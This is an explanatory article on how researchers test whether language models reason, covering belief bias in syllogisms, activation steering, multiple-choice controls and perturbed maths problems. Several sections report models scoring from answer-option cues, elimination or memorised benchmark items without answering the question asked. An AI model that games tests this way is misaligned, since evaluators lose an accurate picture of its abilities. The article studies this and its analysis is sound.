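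When the conclusion was plausible, Qwen3-14B accepted 97.3% of valid arguments and 9.2% of invalid ones. When it was implausible, the model accepted 60.9% and 2.9%. This gives

d′ for plausible conclusions = z(0.973) − z(0.092) ≈ 3.3,

d′ for implausible conclusions = z(0.609) − z(0.029) ≈ 2.2.

The model's threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, is −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is about −0.3 for plausible conclusions, which is slightly lenient, and about 0.8 for implausible ones, which is strict. So plausibility changed both the model's threshold and its discrimination.

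The change in discrimination is the opposite of that in Evans and colleagues' 1983 study, where students told valid from invalid arguments better when they disbelieved the conclusion. Six of the ten models have no one-word rate of 0% or 100%, and all six have a higher d′ for plausible conclusions, by 0.1 to 1.1. These estimates are rough. Each of Qwen3-14B's rates comes from only 75 to 120 arguments, and the difference of 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.4 even if the arguments are independent.

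One possible cause is that the model confuses validity with soundness. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so a model that rejected arguments because of their false premises would make many errors on valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Such arguments account for 34 of Qwen3-14B's 50 errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models learn this confusion from their training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises, but they did not test the idea.

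### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the content effect inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

They first recorded the model's activations just before it answered. For each layer, they averaged the activations for the arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. This gave a direction in activation space from "invalid" towards "valid". They found a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether 1,056 separate statements were true or false. In both cases they sorted the items by the model's answers, whether or not those were correct.

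They then used activation steering to test whether these directions affected the answers. They added the validity direction to the model's activations if it was going to answer "invalid", and subtracted it if it was going to answer "valid". In the early layers this changed almost none of the answers, but in the late layers it reversed nearly all of them. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgements of truth.

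They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the layers where steering worked, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.53 to 0.64 for the two main models. As controls, they found directions for two unrelated distinctions, harmful versus harmless requests and broader versus narrower terms. The similarity of these control directions to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

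The plausibility direction could also reverse judgements of validity in some late layers, and the validity direction could reverse judgements of truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar, by about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

These results show that changing the activations associated with plausibility can change a verdict on validity, but not that such changes normally cause the content effect. A chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity between the directions, so that similarity alone is not enough to produce the effect.

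The shared direction might also represent approval, which is more general than plausibility. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, and the researchers took the activations just before the model produced one of these words. The controls rule out a direction common to every two-way choice, but they are weaker evidence against a direction that represents approval, since neither "harmless" nor the name for a broader term means that a statement or argument is correct.

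The directions also do not show how the model reached its verdict. It might have worked out whether the conclusion followed and then let plausibility influence the result, or it might have worked out very little. If plausibility added the same amount of apparent strength to every argument, d′ would stay the same. In Qwen3-14B, a plausible conclusion raised the apparent strength of valid arguments by about 1.7 standard deviations but that of invalid ones by only 0.6, so a uniform increase cannot be the whole explanation.

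### Removing the bias by steering

Bertolazzi and colleagues also used steering to reduce the content effect. They subtracted the average activations during judgements of truth from the average during judgements of validity, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at one layer. The content effect of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% on conflict items and fell from 99% to about 86% on agreeing items.

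Qwen3-14B's content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and its accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, the same accuracy as with a chain of thought. For both models, the researchers chose the layer that gave the best results, so the method may look more effective than it would be on new arguments.

Maraia and colleagues got larger improvements with a more complicated method. They trained small networks to take a model's activations for an argument about, say, flowers and water and predict its activations for an argument about X and Y. They then steered the model towards the prediction. The average score on their bias-penalized scale rose from 58 to 97.

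The steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate on arguments in ordinary words than the unsteered models were on arguments with letters, so the method did more than remove distracting content. In training, the small networks learned to move towards examples with the same validity and away from examples with the opposite validity. They may have learned to judge validity themselves, and part of the improvement would then have come from them rather than from the language model. The results therefore don't establish that the language models could reason correctly once the distracting content was gone.

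### A competition to remove the content effect

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, made the content effect the subject of one of its 2026 tasks. Teams could enter any kind of system. In the first of four subtasks, the system had to judge whether English syllogisms were valid, whatever their plausibility. The ranking used the formula

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

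where ln is the natural logarithm and both quantities are in percentage points.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, gave a small language model extra training on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced the real-world terms. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, which gives

96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15) = 44.86.

*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 100. The system worked out the logical form of each syllogism, partly with a language model, and then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms.

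The gap between 44.86 and 100 makes the difference look much larger than it is. The test had only 191 syllogisms, so a few errors could produce an apparent content effect by chance. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated how large this chance effect would be for a system that is equally accurate on all four kinds of argument. If *a* is the accuracy as a proportion and *N* the number of arguments of each kind, the expected content effect is about

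200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*)).

With 96.34% accuracy and about 48 arguments of each kind, this comes to 3.1 points. Li and colleagues' system had a content effect of 2.15, so there is no evidence that plausibility influenced it. Only four entries in this subtask had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system would show. The formula also penalizes single mistakes heavily. Li and colleagues report that a commercial model with one wrong answer out of 191 scored 57.68, and that correcting this answer raised the score to 100.

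SemEval's content effect also differs from Bertolazzi and colleagues' because it includes any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had a language model translate each syllogism into logical notation, which a program then checked for validity. The program's output does not depend on plausibility, yet the combined system had a content effect of 26.28. The language model often mistranslated the arguments, which made valid ones look invalid whether or not they were plausible. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula gives this system a content effect of about −0.02.

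### What a table of valid forms shows about reasoning

Each of the three statements in a syllogism is one of four types ("all", "no", "some" or "some … not"), and the terms can appear in four arrangements. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible forms. A table can list them all and mark the 24 that are valid if every category has at least one member.

If reasoning means reliably getting the right answer, Fu and colleagues' system reasons about syllogisms, at least when it identifies their form correctly. Looking up the form doesn't count as reasoning if reasoning means a search through intermediate steps, because logicians did the inference when they worked out which forms are valid. The system's answers are still correct for a good reason, since validity depends only on form.

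Correct answers on conflict items can show that a model does not rely on plausibility, but a model that had memorized the 24 valid forms would also answer correctly. A model could easily have learned these forms, since they are standard in logic textbooks. This kind of memorization could not explain success on the ordering problems with a thousand names.

A model that used such a table would still have to recognize the form in ordinary English. Akinfaderin and Diallo's system failed at this step. It treated "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass, as a statement of the form "no humans are…". The validity checker then correctly judged an argument that differed from the original.

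### Arguments that do not fit the table

*LogicSkills*, a benchmark by Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), uses a much wider range of arguments. A program generates three to five premises, which can describe relations, as in "A human chased a donkey that chased it", and a model must decide which of six conclusions follow. A table of syllogisms would be little help with these. On average, the models scored about the same when the arguments were written in nonsense words (84.4%) as when they were in English (83.0%), which is evidence that they did not depend on familiar content. But the comparison did not deliberately set plausibility against validity, so it does not test models on conflict items.

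Rabern and colleagues also asked language models to show why an argument is invalid by constructing a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Take the argument "All raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; so Zindle is a rath." One countermodel contains Zindle and one other individual. Both are uffish, but only the other individual is a rath. A program checks whether the proposed world is a countermodel, so a language model cannot get credit just for answering "invalid".

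| Model | Judging which conclusions follow | Constructing countermodels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 13.3% |
| o3 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually picked out the right conclusions but could rarely construct a countermodel. This does not prove that they guessed or relied on association, because they might have derived the conclusions that follow from the premises and rejected the rest without looking for a counterexample. The two skills can also develop separately. When Rabern and colleagues trained a small model on 100,000 countermodel problems, its score on new ones rose from 0% to 23%, but it did not get better at judging validity.

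The result for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, is much harder to explain without assuming that the model reasons. It could not produce a working countermodel to a newly generated argument just by judging plausibility or recalling a memorized list of syllogisms. It might still use an unknown shortcut, but that shortcut would have to produce countermodels that pass the check almost every time.

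None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, a paper from January 2026, covers GPT-5, which was released in 2025. For each of the 256 forms of syllogism, the model had to decide whether the statements could all be true together and, if so, draw a diagram of overlapping circles. When the syllogisms used ordinary words, it decided correctly for 255 forms, but its explanation was wrong for 16 of those. Even a nearly perfect score can therefore include answers that the model did not correctly justify. The test did not compare plausible and implausible conclusions, so it does not measure GPT-5's content effect.

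On a test with equal numbers of agreeing and conflict items, a model that is right 99% of the time must be right on at least 98% of the conflict items, so any content effect must be small. The commercial model that made one error in the SemEval test was at least this accurate, so plausibility cannot explain its score.

These tests also define plausibility simply. Bertolazzi and colleagues count true conclusions as plausible and false ones as implausible, and SemEval's data also has only two categories. "Some dogs are cats" is obviously false, which may cue a model to treat the question as a logic problem. In a medical or legal argument, an unsupported conclusion may be merely likely, or may repeat what people usually say. A model that handles obvious falsehoods well could still accept a conclusion of that kind when it does not follow.

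## Multiple-choice exams with the question or the right answer removed

Most benchmarks are multiple-choice exams rather than tests of whether an argument is valid, and the options themselves can hint at the right answer. The right option may be the longest, the most carefully worded or the only one of its kind, and a test-taker who notices this can score well without working anything out.

As a control, researchers can hide the questions in a multiple-choice exam, so that any score above chance has to come from the options. They can also replace the right option with "None of the other answers", so that recognizing a familiar answer no longer helps.

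### Answering from the options alone

Tests that withhold part of the input became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports or contradicts another (the hypothesis). Poliak and colleagues gave models only the hypothesis. A model that still beats chance must be using patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses. If writers tended to produce contradictions by adding "not", for example, a model could label any sentence containing "not" a contradiction.

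In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) applied the idea to 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (57 mostly college-level subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 fields). Each model answered with the question visible and with it hidden, each time with and without a chain of thought.

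Every model scored well above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where blind guessing would give about 25%. A chain of thought significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the question hidden, and in at least 25 with it visible. Longer reasoning added little to the options-only scores. GPT-5 Mini wrote much more at higher effort settings, but its accuracy rose only slightly.

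On SuperGPQA, three of the models scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately, so their scores with the question are weak evidence that they were answering it. With a chain of thought, the gap between the two scores widened noticeably.

One ARC item shows how a model can succeed without the question. It asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model picked the glass bottle.

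Balepur and colleagues classified the strategies in 180 chains of thought for ARC items. The models sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing a number because it looked "messy", but more often they recalled facts about the options, discarded false statements, noticed patterns or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

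A model that reconstructs the question and then answers it has used the knowledge the item was meant to test. But these percentages cover only cases where a model guessed at the question, so they do not show what share of all correct options-only answers were produced this way. The models might also have remembered some questions from training, although none of their guesses matched a question word for word. The classification also relies on the chains of thought, which Balepur and colleagues treat as "soft evidence" of what the models did.

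### Whether models use the shortcuts that exist

Success without the question shows that the options contain enough information to pick out the right one, but not that the model relied on this information when it could read the question. A physics teacher might also pick the car engine from the options alone, but would use the knowledge that engines burn fuel to answer the full question.

If a model can answer an item from its options alone, a correct answer on the full item doesn't show whether it reasoned or exploited the options, since either could produce that answer. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC with the questions removed. The usual correction for guessing lowers this to 41%, a rough estimate of how many items GPT-5 can answer from the options alone. Any score above 55.7% on the full test must depend on the question in some way.

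A model that scores low when the question is removed may still rely on shortcuts that use the question, such as choosing the option that shares the most words with it.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish cases where models reconstruct the missing question from cases where they exploit a cue in the options. Three models answer each item from the options alone and then guess what the question was. The method flags an item as having a shortcut if the majority answer is right but the guessed question does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the items correctly without the question, but the method flagged 6%. It flagged 12% of the items in MMLU and 31% in HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text.

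These rates are approximate because the GPT-5 judge that compared the questions agreed with a human annotator on 82% of a sample. The method also counts lucky guesses as shortcuts. A model that fails to infer the question and picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time, so luck could account for much of the 12% in MMLU.

If models use these shortcuts on complete items, they should do better on the flagged ones. In the study, ten models averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged items across the 12 benchmarks. They did worse on the flagged items in TruthfulQA (60% against 78%) and better only in SuperGPQA (53% against 47%). Leaving out the flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models. The comparison is not decisive, because badly written questions are harder to reconstruct and harder to answer, which could hide a benefit from shortcuts.

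### Removing the options instead

Another approach is to remove the options and have the model write its own answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) first measured how much information the options contain. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, and tested it on items it had not trained on.

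Given only the answer options, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 19% and 34%. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and these seem to have made the right answer easier to pick out. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The trained model's score is therefore better evidence of how much information the options contain about the right answer than of how much of it an ordinary model uses.

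Chandak and colleagues then had models answer in their own words and used a second language model to compare each answer with the reference answer, a method they call answer matching. To check the method, they graded 800 answers by hand. The best models for matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

They also tested answer matching on MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can check answers written without options. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26. In 85% of the multiple-choice disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer unaided. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by over 20% without the options, and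 the best model they tested scored 60%.

Answer matching cannot replace every multiple-choice test. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions because, without the options, they were too vague or had several right answers. Matching also cannot show whether a model worked out its free-form answer or remembered it.

Guessing explains only part of the gap between the two formats. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually try to solve a multiple-choice problem first. If their result is not among the options, they try again or check each option in turn. This raises the score, but it is a sensible use of the options, since a student can catch an arithmetic slip the same way.

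*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models' scores with and without answer options. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% when they could reason while seeing the options, while o3 scored 77% without them. The reasoning models worked out a wrong answer and then chose the option closest to it in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with the options and wrong without them. Part of the gap may also come from the grading, since a program marked the free answers by strict rules.

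Elimination is another way to use the options. If one of four options must be right and three are wrong, the fourth is right. That inference is valid, but it relies on the exam format guaranteeing that one option is right, and a doctor or an engineer usually has no such guarantee.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the options of several questions into one list to measure how much elimination adds to scores. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, a model had to match five questions about a passage to answers in a list of 20, so ruling out three options no longer settled a question. Scores fell only from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but from 70.4% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

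When the researchers replaced the wrong options with right answers to questions about other passages, every model did at least as well as on the ordinary items, so the longer list was not the cause. Ruling out wrong options therefore seems to explain little of the stronger model's score on this test, but a good part of the weaker one's.

### Replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers"

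The other control keeps the question and removes the right answer. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right option in each item with "None of the other answers", which then became the right option. This phrase is unrelated to the subject of the question, so a model cannot choose it by remembering the answer to each question. The researchers reasoned that the model would have to reject all the other options.

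The experiment covered 16 models, using 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private Spanish university entrance exam. On the English version of MMLU, the accuracy of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 89% to 65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 from 66% to 9%.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues report drops of 10% to 93% of the original score. The smallest was DeepSeek-R1-70B's fall from 60% to 54% on the private exam. The average drop was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exam, and the researchers attribute the difference partly to the presence of MMLU questions in the models' training data. In a summary of the journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), they conclude that models still struggle to reason by elimination, but that models trained to reason lose much less than others.

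Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same substitution in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions with a chain of thought. The last column of the table is an added calculation, explained below.

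| Model | Original | Modified | Drop in points | Rejection rate needed per wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 94% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 75% |

(The running text of the article attaches three of these drops to the wrong models, but its table is consistent.)

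Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. They took a drop in score as a sign that the model was matching patterns instead.

### How much a sound reasoner would lose

However, the modified item doesn't require quite the same reasoning as the original. A test-taker can answer the original by seeing that one option is better than the others, and *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models often do this. In the modified item, the only right option is "none", so the test-taker has to judge whether each of the others is correct and reject them all.

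Suppose a reasoner correctly rejects any given wrong option 95% of the time. With three wrong options and independent errors, the chance of rejecting all three is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

A reasoner that scored 95% on the original items would lose about nine points after the substitution if its errors were independent, even though it reasoned just as well. The loss could range from zero, if the errors always fell on the same items, to ten points, if they never coincided.

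The last column of the table reverses the calculation, giving the rate at which a model would have to reject each wrong option to get its modified score, assuming four options per item and independent errors. DeepSeek-R1's drop of 8.8 points is about what the imagined reasoner would lose, so it isn't evidence of pattern matching. The four models that were not trained to reason dropped too far to explain this way, unless they judge individual options much less reliably.

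Someone who can work out the answer before looking at the options does just as well when "none of the above" replaces the right answer. If they calculate 42 and don't find it in the list, they choose "none of the above". Accuracy should therefore drop less in subjects where answers can be worked out without the options. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, which tested 28 models on MMLU questions altered in this way. Accuracy fell by less than a fifth in college mathematics, but by about half or more in business ethics.

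Another problem is that "none" may not be the right answer. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus", but without it, "an embryo" is close enough to be tempting. Some options marked wrong are also correct. The *BenchMarker* study points out an MMLU-Pro question about the change in an element's atomic number, where the official answer is "zero" but "does not change" is marked wrong. If "zero" were removed, a model that correctly chose "does not change" would lose the point.

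Such items may be common. The clinician in Bedi and colleagues' study approved only 68 of 100 questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues had no such expert check, but they used a program to filter out questions whose options would clash with the new one, such as "all of the above". Some of the drop they report could therefore come from questions where "none" was not clearly right.

The medical study has the opposite weakness. Its questions are well checked, but there are only 68 of them, and DeepSeek-R1's drop is just six questions. Bedi and colleagues call this drop statistically significant, using McNemar's test, which compares how many questions a model lost with how many it gained. In the test's exact form, a net loss of six is significant at the usual 5% level only if the model gained none. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points, but the endpoints of all the intervals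 are multiples of 1/74, which suggests that the calculation used 74 questions instead of 68. Llama-3.3-70B's drop of 38 points is large enough that these problems matter little.

### Reluctance to choose "none"

GPT-3.5 scored 9% on the modified MMLU questions, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Poor reasoning alone would not produce such a low score, so the model must have been avoiding the option "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that it did so because this option is usually wrong in ordinary exams. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper, had reported that a model with 52 billion parameters seemed strongly biased against "none of the above".

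People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions. This drop is about a third of the original score, similar to GPT-4o's drop on MMLU.

The exact wording of the option also affects accuracy. When Tam and colleagues changed "None of the above" to "Answer not found", which calls for the same reasoning, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini fell from 48% to 38%, and that of a small Llama model fell from 32% to 13%.

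They then gave another small Llama model extra training on questions with a "none" option. Its accuracy when "none" was right doubled, from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (63.2% and 63.6%). When "none" was wrong, its accuracy fell from 64% to 55%. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the model choosing "none" more often. That may not explain all of it, since the average of its accuracy when "none" was right and when it was wrong rose from 46% to 56%.

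In some tests, models usually choose "none of the above" when it is correct. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes tests in which it was the only right answer. The models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random. When the other options were the question's own wrong answers, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% of the time on a set of European human rights cases. Difficulty in rejecting plausible options can explain this range, but a general bias against the phrase cannot.

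Reasoning models may choose "none" too often. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and made "none" the right answer for a quarter of the items, reasoning models picked it 56% of the time, compared with 30% for other models. The reasoning models' chains of thought often treated the item as a trick question.

As with belief bias, a single rate cannot distinguish between how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it chooses "none". That also requires measuring how often the model chooses "none" when another option is right.

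Eltahir and colleagues report both figures for QuALITY questions with "none of these" among the options.

| Model | Chose "none" when it was right | Chose "none" when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76% | 16% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 27% | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44% | 15% | 0.9 |

The d′ values are calculated from their rates, again assuming bell curves of equal width. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B were about equally good at telling when the right answer was missing. Qwen looks much better if judged only by the first column, as in the substitution studies, but it also chose "none" far more often when "none" was wrong.

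### Results for newer models

The models in the two substitution studies date from early 2025 or before. GPT-5 has since scored 95.6% on the ordinary version of MedQA, according to *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, but that score does not show how the model would do with the right answers removed.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested newer models on 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. They deleted the right option and told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and that it would lose a point for a wrong choice. The most useful figure covers only the questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the ordinary test, so ignorance or a lucky guess is an unlikely explanation for an error.

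| Model | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Chose a wrong option on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

When the prompt described the penalty but did not say that all the options might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had always solved, compared with 9% when the prompt included that warning. Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect. The mathematics was the same in every case, so many of the errors made without the warning must have come from how the model interpreted the task. An exam question normally has a right answer among its options, and choosing the closest one is a reasonable response to an apparent misprint.

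The errors that remained under the clearer instruction could have several causes. The model may still have treated the missing answer as a misprint, or it may have needed to see the right option to answer the original question correctly. Some of the other options may also have been correct, since Kim and Jung removed doubtful questions but acknowledge that they may have missed some.

GPT-5 rejected every option on the other 90% of the questions it had always solved. A model that only picks the best-looking option would not do that, so these results are evidence that GPT-5 usually checks the options against its own answer or standard. The evidence would be stronger with a figure for how often it rejects every option when the right answer is among them.

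Mathematics is also the most favourable subject for this test, because a model can calculate the answer first. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on 42% of the questions it had always answered correctly, more than three times its rate in mathematics. The two sets also differ in the number of options per question, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

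## Mathematics problems with changed numbers, wording and clauses

Most mathematics word problems have no answer options for a model to take hints from, but the model's training data may contain the problems or near-copies of them. This is called contamination. It can happen by accident, because benchmarks are on public websites and developers train models on text from the web. Developers commonly remove training text that shares long runs of words with a known benchmark, but this filter can miss reworded or translated copies.

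Perturbations are edits to a problem that keep the right answer or change it in a known way. They can help to distinguish recall from reasoning, and *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how the results should differ. If a small edit changes the right answer, a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons should give the new one. If only the wording changes, the model that reasons should still be right, but the one that relies on memory may fail.

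### Four kinds of change

The table shows one problem changed in four ways. The last two columns give the responses expected from a test-taker who memorized the original answer and from one who memorized the original method (multiply the first two numbers, then subtract the third).

| Change | Problem | Right answer | From a remembered answer | From a remembered method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nina buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 19 | 19 | 19 |
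| New names and numbers | Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives 9 pencils to his sister. How many pencils does he have left? | 47 | 19 | 47 |
| Irrelevant clause | Nina buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils, 3 of which are slightly short, and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 19 | 19 | 19, or 16 if it also subtracts the 3 |
| Old method no longer works | Nina buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils from each box to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 4 | 19 | 19 |
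| Missing premise | Nina buys 4 boxes of pencils and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | Impossible to tell | 19 | A number that relies on an invented box size |

Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal that a model has memorized the answer, but not that it has memorized the method. Adding an irrelevant clause doesn't reliably reveal either, because the original answer is still correct. It mainly tests whether the model can tell which facts matter. To detect a model that applies a familiar method without checking that it fits, testers have to change the problem so that the method no longer works.

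A changed problem is a fair control only if it is about as hard as the original. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing the numbers also changes the problem's mathematical constraints.

### Newly written grade-school problems

Much of this research began with GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style without help from language models.

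They also checked that the two sets were equally hard. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones and succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

Accuracy fell by up to about 8% on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had seen some of it in training. But the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Recall of particular problems had therefore raised some scores, but it could not explain most of the correct answers.

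### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They also made versions with an added clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows five of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
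|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. The paper attracted wide attention, and other researchers soon challenged its statistics and the irrelevant clauses it had added to problems.

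The statistical objection is that 100 problems are too few to measure a small drop. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032,

so it could easily be six points too high or too low. Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is within that range. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this argument in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). They found no significant difference between the original and new problems for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did better. When they compared groups of models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline. The usual error bars may even understate the uncertainty, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that they come out too small on tests with fewer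 than a few hundred items.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that most of the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a problem will solve it whatever the names are, so answers to versions of the same problem should not vary by chance. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed version of a problem it had solved, which is evidence that the model was unreliable even if its average score hardly changed. But people also make slips, and Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed, without measuring them, that such slips are very rare.

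Another objection is that the new problems contain larger numbers. One original problem is about 62 toys, but its template uses totals from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic in this problem correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than one percentage point.

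Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a solution with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight.

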